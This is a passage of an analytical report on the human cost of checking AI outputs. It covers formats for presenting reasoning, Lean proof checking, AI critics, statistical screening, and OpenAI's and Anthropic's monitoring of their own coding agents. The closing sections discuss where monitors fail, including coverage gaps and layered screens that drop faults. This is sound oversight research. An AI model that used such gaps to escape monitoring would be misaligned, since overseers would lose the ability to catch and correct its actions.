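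A company might accept that risk if it bears too little of the harm for checking to be worth the cost. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, a ten-minute check costs $10 and reveals 70% of errors, and each accepted error does $2,000 of harm. Checking one output is then worth $70 to society. If the company bears only $200 of the harm from each error, the check is worth $7 to the company, less than its $10 cost, so the company skips it. Cheaper generation increases the number of unchecked outputs. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that would make companies bear more of the harm.

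Their argument depends on verification continuing to take a lot of human time, which varies by task. In the maze experiments, a highlighted path made wrong answers much easier to spot without making anyone think faster. People have limited hours for checking, but the number of outputs they can check in an hour also depends on how the system presents them. The queue calculation shows that a 20% cut in review time can remove most of a delay. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that make agents' behavior easier to observe, but warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

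They also claim that society's capacity for verification strictly caps the economic value of AI's output, which is too strong because a correct output can be useful even if no one checks it. If 98% of outputs are correct and errors do little harm, a company can do well without checking most outputs. The claim is more plausible for work in which a single error can cause enormous losses.

The supply of skilled reviewers is another concern. Catalini and colleagues argue that when AI takes over junior work, fewer people gain the experience they need to become expert reviewers. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Peter McCrory, one of Wilmers's co-authors, said that Claude can prepare an overview of research in minutes, but its value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

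Anthropic's hiring is consistent with the first step of this argument. The junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and around a third of its machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. But the company was growing fast, and the number of technical hires still increased. It is too early to tell whether fewer junior hires today will mean fewer expert reviewers later, or whether people will learn to review in other ways.

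### Slow review as a brake

Delay can also help. If an agent has to wait for a reviewer's decision before it acts, a mistake cannot spread while it waits, and the system changes things no faster than people can follow. A pause may also give the reviewer time to reconsider or ask a colleague. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction before consequential steps partly for such reasons.

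Anthropic, by contrast, argues that requiring people to approve every action an agent takes adds friction without necessarily improving safety, according to The Decoder. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its argument.

Time in a queue is different from time spent thinking. When a verdict takes 3 hours 20 minutes, the reviewer examines the output for ten minutes, and the output sits in the queue for the other 190. A long queue may make the review worse if the reviewer starts to hurry. The delay protects people only if the agent stops while it waits for the verdict. If it keeps working, a longer delay gives its mistakes more time to spread.

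An organization that wants to slow an agent down can limit how fast it generates outputs. If it limits the agent to five outputs an hour instead of 5.7, it loses 12% of the output but cuts the average time to verdict from 3 hours 20 minutes to one hour. It can also hold back only the actions that are hard to undo. Holding a payment for three hours does almost no harm when the invoice is due in 60 days, but the same delay could do serious harm when the action is a repair to software that attackers are already exploiting.

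## Presenting reasoning so that it can be checked faster

An organization can also shorten the queue by making each review quicker. Reviewers mostly see reasoning as plain text, but researchers have tried presenting it as diagrams, with colored highlights, in self-contained steps, and as summaries. These methods work with existing models, unlike prover-verifier games, which train a model to write checkable solutions.

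### Interactive displays of short solutions

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared four ways of showing the same solution to a school mathematics problem:

- **Plain text** gave the steps one after another, as a chatbot would.
- **Interactive text** revealed one step at a time. A panel beside it held the problem and a summary of its numbers, and each quantity had its own color throughout.
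- **Pseudo-code** turned each step into a line that defined or updated a variable, and readers could step through the lines like a program.
- **The graph** drew quantities as boxes and calculations as arrows between them, running from left to right.

The solutions had four to seven steps. Each wrong solution contained an error of one of nine types, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates and dropped four who had worked unusually fast or slowly. The other 125 each reviewed ten solutions in one format, without a time limit. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

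| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text by a statistically significant margin on both measures of accuracy, but none was significantly faster. The graph saved an average of 6.8 seconds, while times within each group had a standard deviation of about 40 seconds. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and times, so at least two of the three figures are probably misprints. The conclusions about accuracy rest on the separate comparisons between pairs of formats, which have their own figures.

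A saving of 6.8 seconds is about 10% of the review. If the saving were real and ten-minute reviews also became 10% shorter, the average time to verdict in a queue with 5.7 arrivals an hour would fall from 3 hours 20 minutes to about one hour.

The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. They shared the side panel, the problem summary and the colors, so those features may have helped more than the graph itself, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

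The displays also had an advantage they would lack in ordinary use, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet built them from text in which a tag already marked the wrong step. When nobody knows where the error is, a model that converts a trace into a graph might silently correct the error or leave it out.

### When nine solutions in ten are wrong

Each participant saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one. Zhou and colleagues report 85.6% as an error detection rate, but it is the share of correct verdicts across all ten solutions. Someone who marked every solution as wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups.

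When one solution in ten is correct, the earlier formula for accuracy becomes 0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *u*), where *c* is the share of errors caught and *u* is the share of correct solutions rejected. Since *u* is between 0 and 1, people with the graph caught between 84.0% and 95.1% of the errors, and people with plain text caught between 70.6% and 81.7%. The graph therefore raised the share of errors caught by between 2 and 25 percentage points. The overall scores give almost no information about how many correct solutions people rejected.

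Whether the graph is worth using in ordinary work could depend on that missing number. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the graph raises the share of errors caught from 76% to 90%, roughly the middle of each range. Reviewers would catch seven more errors, but they would also reject 9.5 more correct outputs for each percentage point that the graph adds to *u*.

People who are shown errors in nine out of ten solutions also learn to expect them. The luggage searchers in Wolfe's experiments missed far more targets when targets were rare, and a graph might not prevent people from missing rare errors in the same way. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but they wanted to cover all nine error types and thought that the 18 solutions needed for an even split would tire people.

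### More structure, more false alarms

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, did measure false alarms, and plain text came out best. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering in six formats, with traces of about four steps. Fifty people looked for errors in a mix of correct traces and traces with one planted error. The table shows the four formats that laid out the most reasoning.

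| Format | Chosen as favorite | Correct traces wrongly flagged | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People's impressions of a format can differ widely from their performance with it. More participants chose the subproblem format than any other as the best for locating errors, yet it produced the most false alarms.

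These percentages are based on few judgements. Each participant saw each format once in this task, so 7.7% is probably 2 of 26 and 20.8% is probably 5 of 24. That difference could be due to chance. The gap in locating errors between plain text and the planned format is much too large for chance alone, but only six of the plain traces contained an error, and a few unusually obvious errors could account for part of the gap.

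The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same steps on the screen, which can make them easier to find. Lim and colleagues had the model write different text for each format, so a planned solution came with a plan that readers also had to check. Extra structure in the text gives readers more to examine and more to suspect.

### Why highlights can speed up a wrong acceptance

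In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and then mark the same facts wherever they appeared in the answer. Readers saw each fact in the same color in both places.

To test the highlights, Nguyen and colleagues took 120 answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions, half of them wrong. They assigned 63 students to see answers either with or without highlights. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each and no scratch paper.

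| | Plain text | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time, all answers | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |

Highlights cut the average time by 24% but raised overreliance from 28% to 45%. Nguyen and colleagues report a single average time for right and wrong answers combined, so the time saved may have differed between the two.

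A matching color shows only that the model copied a fact from the question, not that it used the fact correctly or found every fact it needed. In one question that misled people, a passage described three field goals by the same kicker in the last quarter of a football game. The model highlighted two of them and answered "two". In another, the model highlighted the right quantities but multiplied 17 by 241 to get 4,100 instead of 4,097. Readers who compared the colors would have found that everything matched in both answers.

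The first example is more worrying because the model's mistake also determined what it highlighted, which drew attention to the two field goals it had counted and away from the one it had missed. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, highlighting exposed errors because the colored path visibly ran through a wall.

Part of the result comes from how Nguyen and colleagues scored timeouts. When time ran out, they recorded the verdict as "incorrect", which counted as a success on wrong answers and a failure on correct ones. People with plain text were slower and probably ran out of time more often. If they did so on 10% of answers and people with highlights never did, then among the answers people finished judging, those with plain text would have been more accurate on both correct answers (87.6% against 84.5%) and wrong ones (69.1% against 54.8%). Timeouts could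 therefore explain the whole benefit of highlights on correct answers. They could explain the whole harm on wrong answers only if people with plain text had run out of time on about 38% of them, which seems unlikely when the average time was 62 seconds.

Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless estimate that highlights would raise reviewers' overall accuracy by about three percentage points on typical test questions, because models answer most of these correctly. By their formula, highlights help when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The following results apply the experiment's rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

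| | Plain text | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 36 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Right outputs rejected | 201 of 950 | 147 of 950 |
| Correct decisions overall | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Reviewing time | 17.3 hours | 13.1 hours |

A reviewer who approved everything unread would be 95% accurate, so higher overall accuracy is a poor reason to adopt highlights. Highlights save four hours and prevent 54 needless rejections, but reviewers miss nine more errors. They are therefore worth using to check homework answers but not drug doses.

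### Self-contained steps

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to reduce how much a reader has to remember. Schröppel prompted the model, using one worked example, to divide its solution into steps that a reader could check separately. Each step stated its goal, the premises it used and its result. Readers could click on a statement to see which earlier ones it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could write a correction at that step, and the model would keep the earlier steps and redo the rest.

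Eighty people recruited online each checked four solutions to school mathematics problems. Two of the four were wrong, and the errors were the model's own rather than planted. Thirty-seven people saw the new format and 43 saw ordinary traces.

| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
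| People who recognized at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Average correction rate among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format significantly easier and more useful, but they did not judge or correct solutions any better. All three measures of performance were lower with it, though each difference could be due to chance. The model also wrote the two groups' solutions under different prompts, so one set of errors may have been harder to spot.

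Schröppel suggests that the new format's length may have cancelled out its benefit. A step that repeats its premises saves the reader from scrolling back but takes longer to read. The model's output averaged 1,089 tokens in the new format and 345 in the ordinary one. Some of the extra tokens were tags that readers never saw, but Schröppel notes that the reasoning itself was also wordier.

### A tool for finding errors in long traces

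After their survey of nine experienced users, Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, which is meant for traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. It flags suspicious steps in three stages:

1. GPT-5 labels the role of each sentence, such as planning, calculating or expressing doubt. It then picks out the claims that someone could check and identifies the earlier statements on which each one depends.
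2. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about each claim. It flags a claim if the evidence contradicts it, if sources conflict, or if it finds none.
3. GPT-5 translates each claim and its premises into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tests whether the claim follows. Even a small unstated assumption triggers a flag.

The reader sees the steps along a line, with flagged steps in red and arcs connecting them to the later steps they affect. A second view groups the steps under short summaries, and the original text stays alongside. Clicking a flag shows the evidence or premises behind it.

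In a test on 13 traces, ReasonDiag flagged 80% of the wrong sentences on average, but only 31% of its flags were right. When GPT-5 was simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, it flagged 66% of the wrong ones, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues accept the extra false flags because a reader can dismiss them, but has to search the whole trace to find an error that wasn't flagged.

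Suppose a trace contains 90 checkable claims, ten of them wrong. At its average rates, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 claims, including eight of the ten errors. At 30 seconds per claim, a reviewer could check the flagged claims in 13 minutes, instead of 45 minutes for all 90, but would miss the two unflagged errors.

False alarms also tend to cluster, because the tool flags steps that depend on a flagged step. In one trace, it misread a source and rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers, which led to a run of 18 flagged steps. A reader who follows such a run back to its start can dismiss most of it at once.

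Sixteen people with varied academic backgrounds used ReasonDiag on two traces that contained errors. One participant, a mathematics student with little knowledge of AI, worked on the 97-step subtraction trace. She selected the final answer, saw from its red outline that it depended on an error, and followed the red path back to the error's source, a borrowing mistake.

On average, participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. Some found the diagrams cluttered. When a step had many connections, one participant said, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which."

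Chen and colleagues did not have anyone do the same tasks with plain text, although they conclude that ReasonDiag helps people more than plain text does. They also did not measure how long people took or what share of the errors they found. Participants in *ReTrace* (2025), a study of another visualization tool, also reported a lower mental load with the tool than with the raw text, which one of them called "a book without chapters". Ratings like these are weak evidence of better checking, because people in the studies by Lim and colleagues and Schröppel liked formats that did not help them find errors.

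### What summaries leave out

A summary saves time by removing most of the text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the full reasoning of Claude models is about five times as long as the summary that users see. At that ratio, a 20,000-token trace becomes a 4,000-token summary, and reading time falls from an hour to 12 minutes.

The same study compared summaries with full traces on competition mathematics problems. In 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8, the full reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. Reviewers have more reason to suspect a derivation that was written to reach a known answer. The study attributes distortions in the summaries to the less capable model that wrote them. Its figures do not show how often a summary omits the step that contains an error.

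A summary can be useful even if it omits some errors. Suppose a reasoning trace with one faulty step takes an hour to read, its summary takes 12 minutes, and a reviewer notices 70% of the errors in what they read. If the summary keeps the faulty step with probability *k*, a reviewer who reads it has a 0.7*k* chance of catching the error. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on the full trace reads only a fifth of it and has a 14% chance, assuming the error is equally likely to be anywhere. The summary is therefore the better use of 12 minutes whenever *k* exceeds 20%. Reading the whole trace would raise the chance to 70%.

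The value of *k* probably depends on the kind of error. A summary is likely to keep a mistaken plan, because the plan organizes everything else. It is more likely to omit a routine fact, as the short summary of the invoice trace omitted the length of February. The model that writes the summary may also remove a contradiction that would have alerted the reader.

ReasonDiag's section summaries avoid some of this risk because readers can open the original steps beneath them. Customers who receive only a summary from Anthropic or OpenAI cannot do that.

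### From a few steps to thousands of words

The largest measured gains come from the shortest material.

| Change from plain text | Material | Time per review | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive graph | 4–7 steps | 7 seconds less, possibly chance | 2 to 25 points more |
| Highlighted facts | Short answers | 15 seconds less | 17 points fewer |
| Self-contained steps | 1,089 tokens instead of 345 | Not compared | No clear change |
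| ReasonDiag | Dozens of steps or more | Not compared | Not compared |
| Summary | About a fifth of the trace | About 80% less reading | Unknown |

None of the improvements in human checking was measured on traces of thousands of words. Zhou and colleagues left out longer problems to avoid overburdening participants. A graph could help more on a long trace, where premises lie further from the conclusions drawn from them, or it could become the tangle of lines that ReasonDiag's users complained about.

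Improving how each step of a long trace is displayed saves limited time, because the reader still has to read every step. Saving more time requires skipping most of the text, which is safe only if something directs the reader to the right parts. Suppose the trace with 90 claims is 20,000 tokens long. In 13 minutes, a reviewer reading from the beginning would cover about 22% of it. If they noticed 70% of the errors in that portion, they would catch about 15% of the total. If they instead spent those minutes on the 26 flags and recognized 70% of the real errors among them, they would catch 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

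## Leaving part of the checking to machines

ReasonDiag saves time by having a program examine every claim and flag a few for the reader to concentrate on. Machines can take over more of the review. A proof checker can verify an entire argument, a second model can criticize the first model's answer, and an automatic screen can select which outputs a person sees. The time each method saves depends on what the person still has to understand.

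### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from stated definitions and assumptions. In Lean, a checker popular with mathematicians, the user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. Lean rejects the proof unless every step applies one of a fixed set of logical rules to a definition, an assumption or an earlier result.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, since the checker is a small program that people have verified. This is a little too strong for Lean, which had a bug in 2026 that could have let it accept an invalid proof. Even so, Lean checks the last step of a proof as thoroughly as the first,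 which a tired reviewer may not do.

In the invoice example, the model could not simply state in Lean that February has 28 days. It would have to derive that from a definition of the calendar, and if the definition included leap years, the derivation would fail for 2028. But if the definition left them out, Lean would accept 2 April as the deadline. Someone would still have to check the definition for that mistake, but only once for all invoices.

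### Reading the statement instead of the proof

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude wrote the 13-million-line Lean version in 11 days. Reading that version once, at one second per line, would take about 3,600 hours, but the statement of the theorem is only two lines long.

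Even two lines can contain a mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of the theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that leaves the statement true but weaker than the author meant is more dangerous, because then the proof can succeed.

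Some statements are much longer once they include their definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. At a minute per line, a specialist would need 93 hours to read those definitions and 167 for the Hodge conjecture.

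Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions in Axiom's statement. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. The same argument would not help with a statement that was true but too weak.

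A reviewer also has to compare the formal statement with what the author claims to have proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code could easily assume so.

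Finally, someone has to run the checker. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he could confirm that it worked only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Formal proof can also replace some reading of code. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

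The proofs build on fuzz testing, in which a program feeds a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. A proof can cover every input up to a set size, including those the fuzz test never tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 small test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

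A person who relies on these proofs doesn't have to read the libraries' code, but does have to understand several limits:

- The proofs cover only the parts of a library that the test programs use.
- They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and real machines may behave differently.
- They don't show that a library gives the right answer. An invoice program that calmly returned 2 April would satisfy the guarantee.

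The property and the model are the same for all 239 test programs, so a reviewer needs to study them only once. If checking which functions each program used then took ten minutes, the whole set would take about 40 hours. Proving that a library gives the right answers would take more human effort, because someone would have to write down the right answers for each library.

### What the Yang–Mills experts checked

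On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof came in two versions, one in Lean and one written in the ordinary way. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) gives the length of the written version as 1,147 pages, almost nine times that of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

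Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the Lean version first. On 3 November they wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a series of public statements, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written proof. On 9 November they announced that they would publish the Lean proof, as Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.

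Douglas and colleagues explained on 25 November that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but "the hard question" is whether it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced. Their review found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as a test was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which proof checkers do not check.

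The experts needed about two weeks, and probably not full time, to review a result whose written proof might have taken years to check line by line. They could do this only because they knew the subject well enough to recognize a theorem that was too weak. An ordinary reviewer could have run Lean and seen it accept the proof, but would have had no way to tell whether the theorem was strong enough.

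The experts withheld the proof for two weeks while they checked it, and even that delay caused controversy. They still think a short, fixed delay is valuable, because readers then get a result with an explanation of what it establishes. But they decided that physicists should settle the policy through open discussion, and until then they are releasing OpenAI's material immediately and marking it as unassessed.

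### AI critics

Most outputs that people review have no formal statement to prove, because no one can define in Lean what makes a borrower reliable or a summary fair. For such outputs, an organization can have a second model, called a critic, look for flaws and describe them to the reviewer. The reviewer then has to understand each criticism and the passage it concerns, and decide whether the criticism is correct.

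In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, which gave the researchers known errors for training and testing. On programs where ChatGPT had made its own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human reviewers' 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than people paid to review the code.

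CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone but reported fewer false ones, so they contributed mainly by dismissing its false criticisms.

Critics have since become much more productive. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were in fact high or critical, according to Anthropic figures reposted by longform.social.

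At those rates, fewer than one check in ten is wasted on a flaw that doesn't exist. But if confirming a flaw takes an hour, checking the 6,202 serious ones would still take one person about three years of full-time work. Ticong reports that Anthropic now regards verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. The figures don't show how many flaws the model missed, because the firms assessed only those it had flagged.

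### When the critic makes the same mistake

The main objection to AI critics, which Catalini and colleagues also raise, is that the critic and the author may have the same blind spots. If both models learned from similar text that a payment period of 60 days from 1 February ends on 2 April, the critic will find nothing wrong with the invoice trace.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a critic catches a share *d* of the errors that it doesn't itself tend to make, and none of those that it does. If *s* is the share of the author's errors that the critic would also make, it catches

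*d*(1 − *s*)

of them overall. A critic with *d* = 80% that shares half of the author's errors catches only 40%. A test with planted errors could miss this problem.

A reviewer who doesn't know about the overlap will trust an output too much when the critic doesn't object to it. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong and the critic objects to 10% of correct ones. The table shows what happens when the critic raises no objection, using the earlier assumptions that a check reveals 70% of errors and an accepted error costs $200.

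| | Critic catches 80% of errors | Critic catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an output without objections is wrong | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Value of checking it | $1.62 | $4.75 |

A five-minute check costs $5, so a reviewer who believes the 80% figure will see no point in checking. If the true figure is 40%, the check almost pays for itself and would be worth doing if errors cost slightly more.

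Using a critic from a different company may reduce the overlap, but companies train their models on much of the same text. Giving the critic information that the author didn't have may help more. For example, the critic can look up February 2028 in a calendar instead of recalling that 2028 is a leap year, or run a program to test whether it fails. This also makes the reviewer's work easier, because a calendar page or a failed test is quicker to check than an argument.

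### Judging research proposals

For some judgements, there is little a reviewer can look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

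The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even 60% could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest models at other tasks.

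The human figure is also approximate. Baig and colleagues obtained it by picking a researcher at random to score each proposal, so the two scores in a pair could come from different people. Agreement rose to 83% when they used only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but that left 50 of the 92 pairs.

People found the task hard too. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgements made with strong confidence. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a conversation could quickly fix. The researchers' preferences also don't prove which proposals were better, since nobody carried out the proposals.

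One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The reader argued that neither people nor models had enough to work with, since Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores, but ten minutes is a realistic limit for someone with many proposals to review.

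Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, there was some evidence that models focused too much on how well each answered it.

A critic with poor overall judgement can still be useful if it identifies specific flaws, because the reviewer can check whether each flaw is real. If the critic gives only a preference between two proposals, the reviewer has to read both to evaluate that preference, which is the work the critic was supposed to save.

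### Screening 10,000 items

An automatic screen saves time in a different way, by sending people only the items that look suspicious. Suppose a system produces 10,000 items, of which 20 contain real faults. The screen detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound items. It therefore flags

0.9 × 20 + 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 18 + 100 = 118 items.

At ten minutes each, reviewing the items the screen flags takes about 20 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take 1,667. If the items arrive over a week, one person can review the flagged ones in half their working time, while reviewing all of them would take 42 people working full time. The screen misses two faults, and nobody reviews the items that contain them.

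Most flagged items are sound because sound items are much more common than faulty ones. Small changes in the false alarm rate therefore have a large effect on the workload. The screen catches 18 of the 20 faults in each row below.

| False alarm rate | Items flagged | Flagged items with a real fault | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28 | 64% | 5 hours |
| 1% | 118 | 15% | 20 hours |
| 5% | 517 | 3% | 86 hours |

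In practice, making a screen less sensitive to reduce false alarms usually makes it miss more faults as well.

Ten minutes may also be too short. A reviewer of a flagged agent session has to work out what the agent was asked to do, what it did and whether that was acceptable. If the reviewer had to read a 20,000-token trace in full for each session, the 118 items would take 118 hours.

People will also miss some of the faults that the screen flags, but perhaps a smaller share than if they had reviewed everything, because faults are less rare among the flagged items. Without a screen, one item in 500 is faulty, and reviewers who missed 30%, as Wolfe's luggage searchers did when tools were rarest, would catch 14 of the 20 faults. After screening, about one item in seven is faulty, and reviewers who missed 16% of the 18 flagged faults, matching the searchers' miss rate when a tenth of the pictures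 contained a tool, would catch 15. On these assumptions, screening doesn't reduce accuracy and saves almost 99% of the reviewing time.

Finding out how many faults a screen misses is harder. A reviewer who checked 200 unflagged items at random, which would take 33 hours, would have a 96% chance of finding no faults. To be 95% sure that the screen had missed fewer than ten faults, the reviewer would have to check about 2,600 unflagged items without finding a fault, which would take more than 400 hours. Testing the screen on known faults takes less time, and works as long as those faults resemble the real ones.

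### How OpenAI and Anthropic oversee their own agents

OpenAI uses this kind of screening on its internal coding agents. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that in March 2026 the system used GPT-5.4 Thinking to examine each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and sent suspicious cases to people. In five months it had analyzed tens of millions of sessions. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that about 1,000 of them led to moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, and none reached the highest level.

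If the total was 20 million, people reviewed one session in 20,000. At ten minutes each, the alerts would have taken 167 hours in total, or about one working day per week. Reviewing every session would have taken more than three million hours.

So few alerts could mean that serious misbehavior is rare or that the system misses much of it. If faults were as common as in the worked example, 20 million sessions would contain 40,000 faults, and 1,000 alerts could cover at most 2.5% of them. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests, so even fewer came from ordinary work.

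By October 2026, OpenAI had four automated layers of checking, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond after that.

Layers can greatly reduce human work, but each one can also discard a real fault. Suppose each of four layers passes on 95% of the faults and 10% of the sound items it receives, and the layers make their mistakes independently. Of the 10,000 items, about 16 faulty ones and one sound one would reach people, who could review them in under three hours. But the layers would miss about four faults, twice as many as the single screen would. If the layers rely on similar models, they will tend to raise the same false alarms, and more sound items will reach people.

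A screen also misses every fault in activity it doesn't cover. One that detects 90% of faults but covers only half of the sessions catches 45% overall. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested OpenAI's system in 2026 and found that it did not at first cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

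Oversight of agents is one of three measurements that Anthropic began publishing in September 2026, along with how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* defines oversight as the company's ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems. The ability to intervene matters because screening a session only after it ends cannot stop a harmful action during it.

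The amount of work to oversee is also growing quickly. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Both companies measure their own oversight and have an interest in good results. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor the figures themselves.
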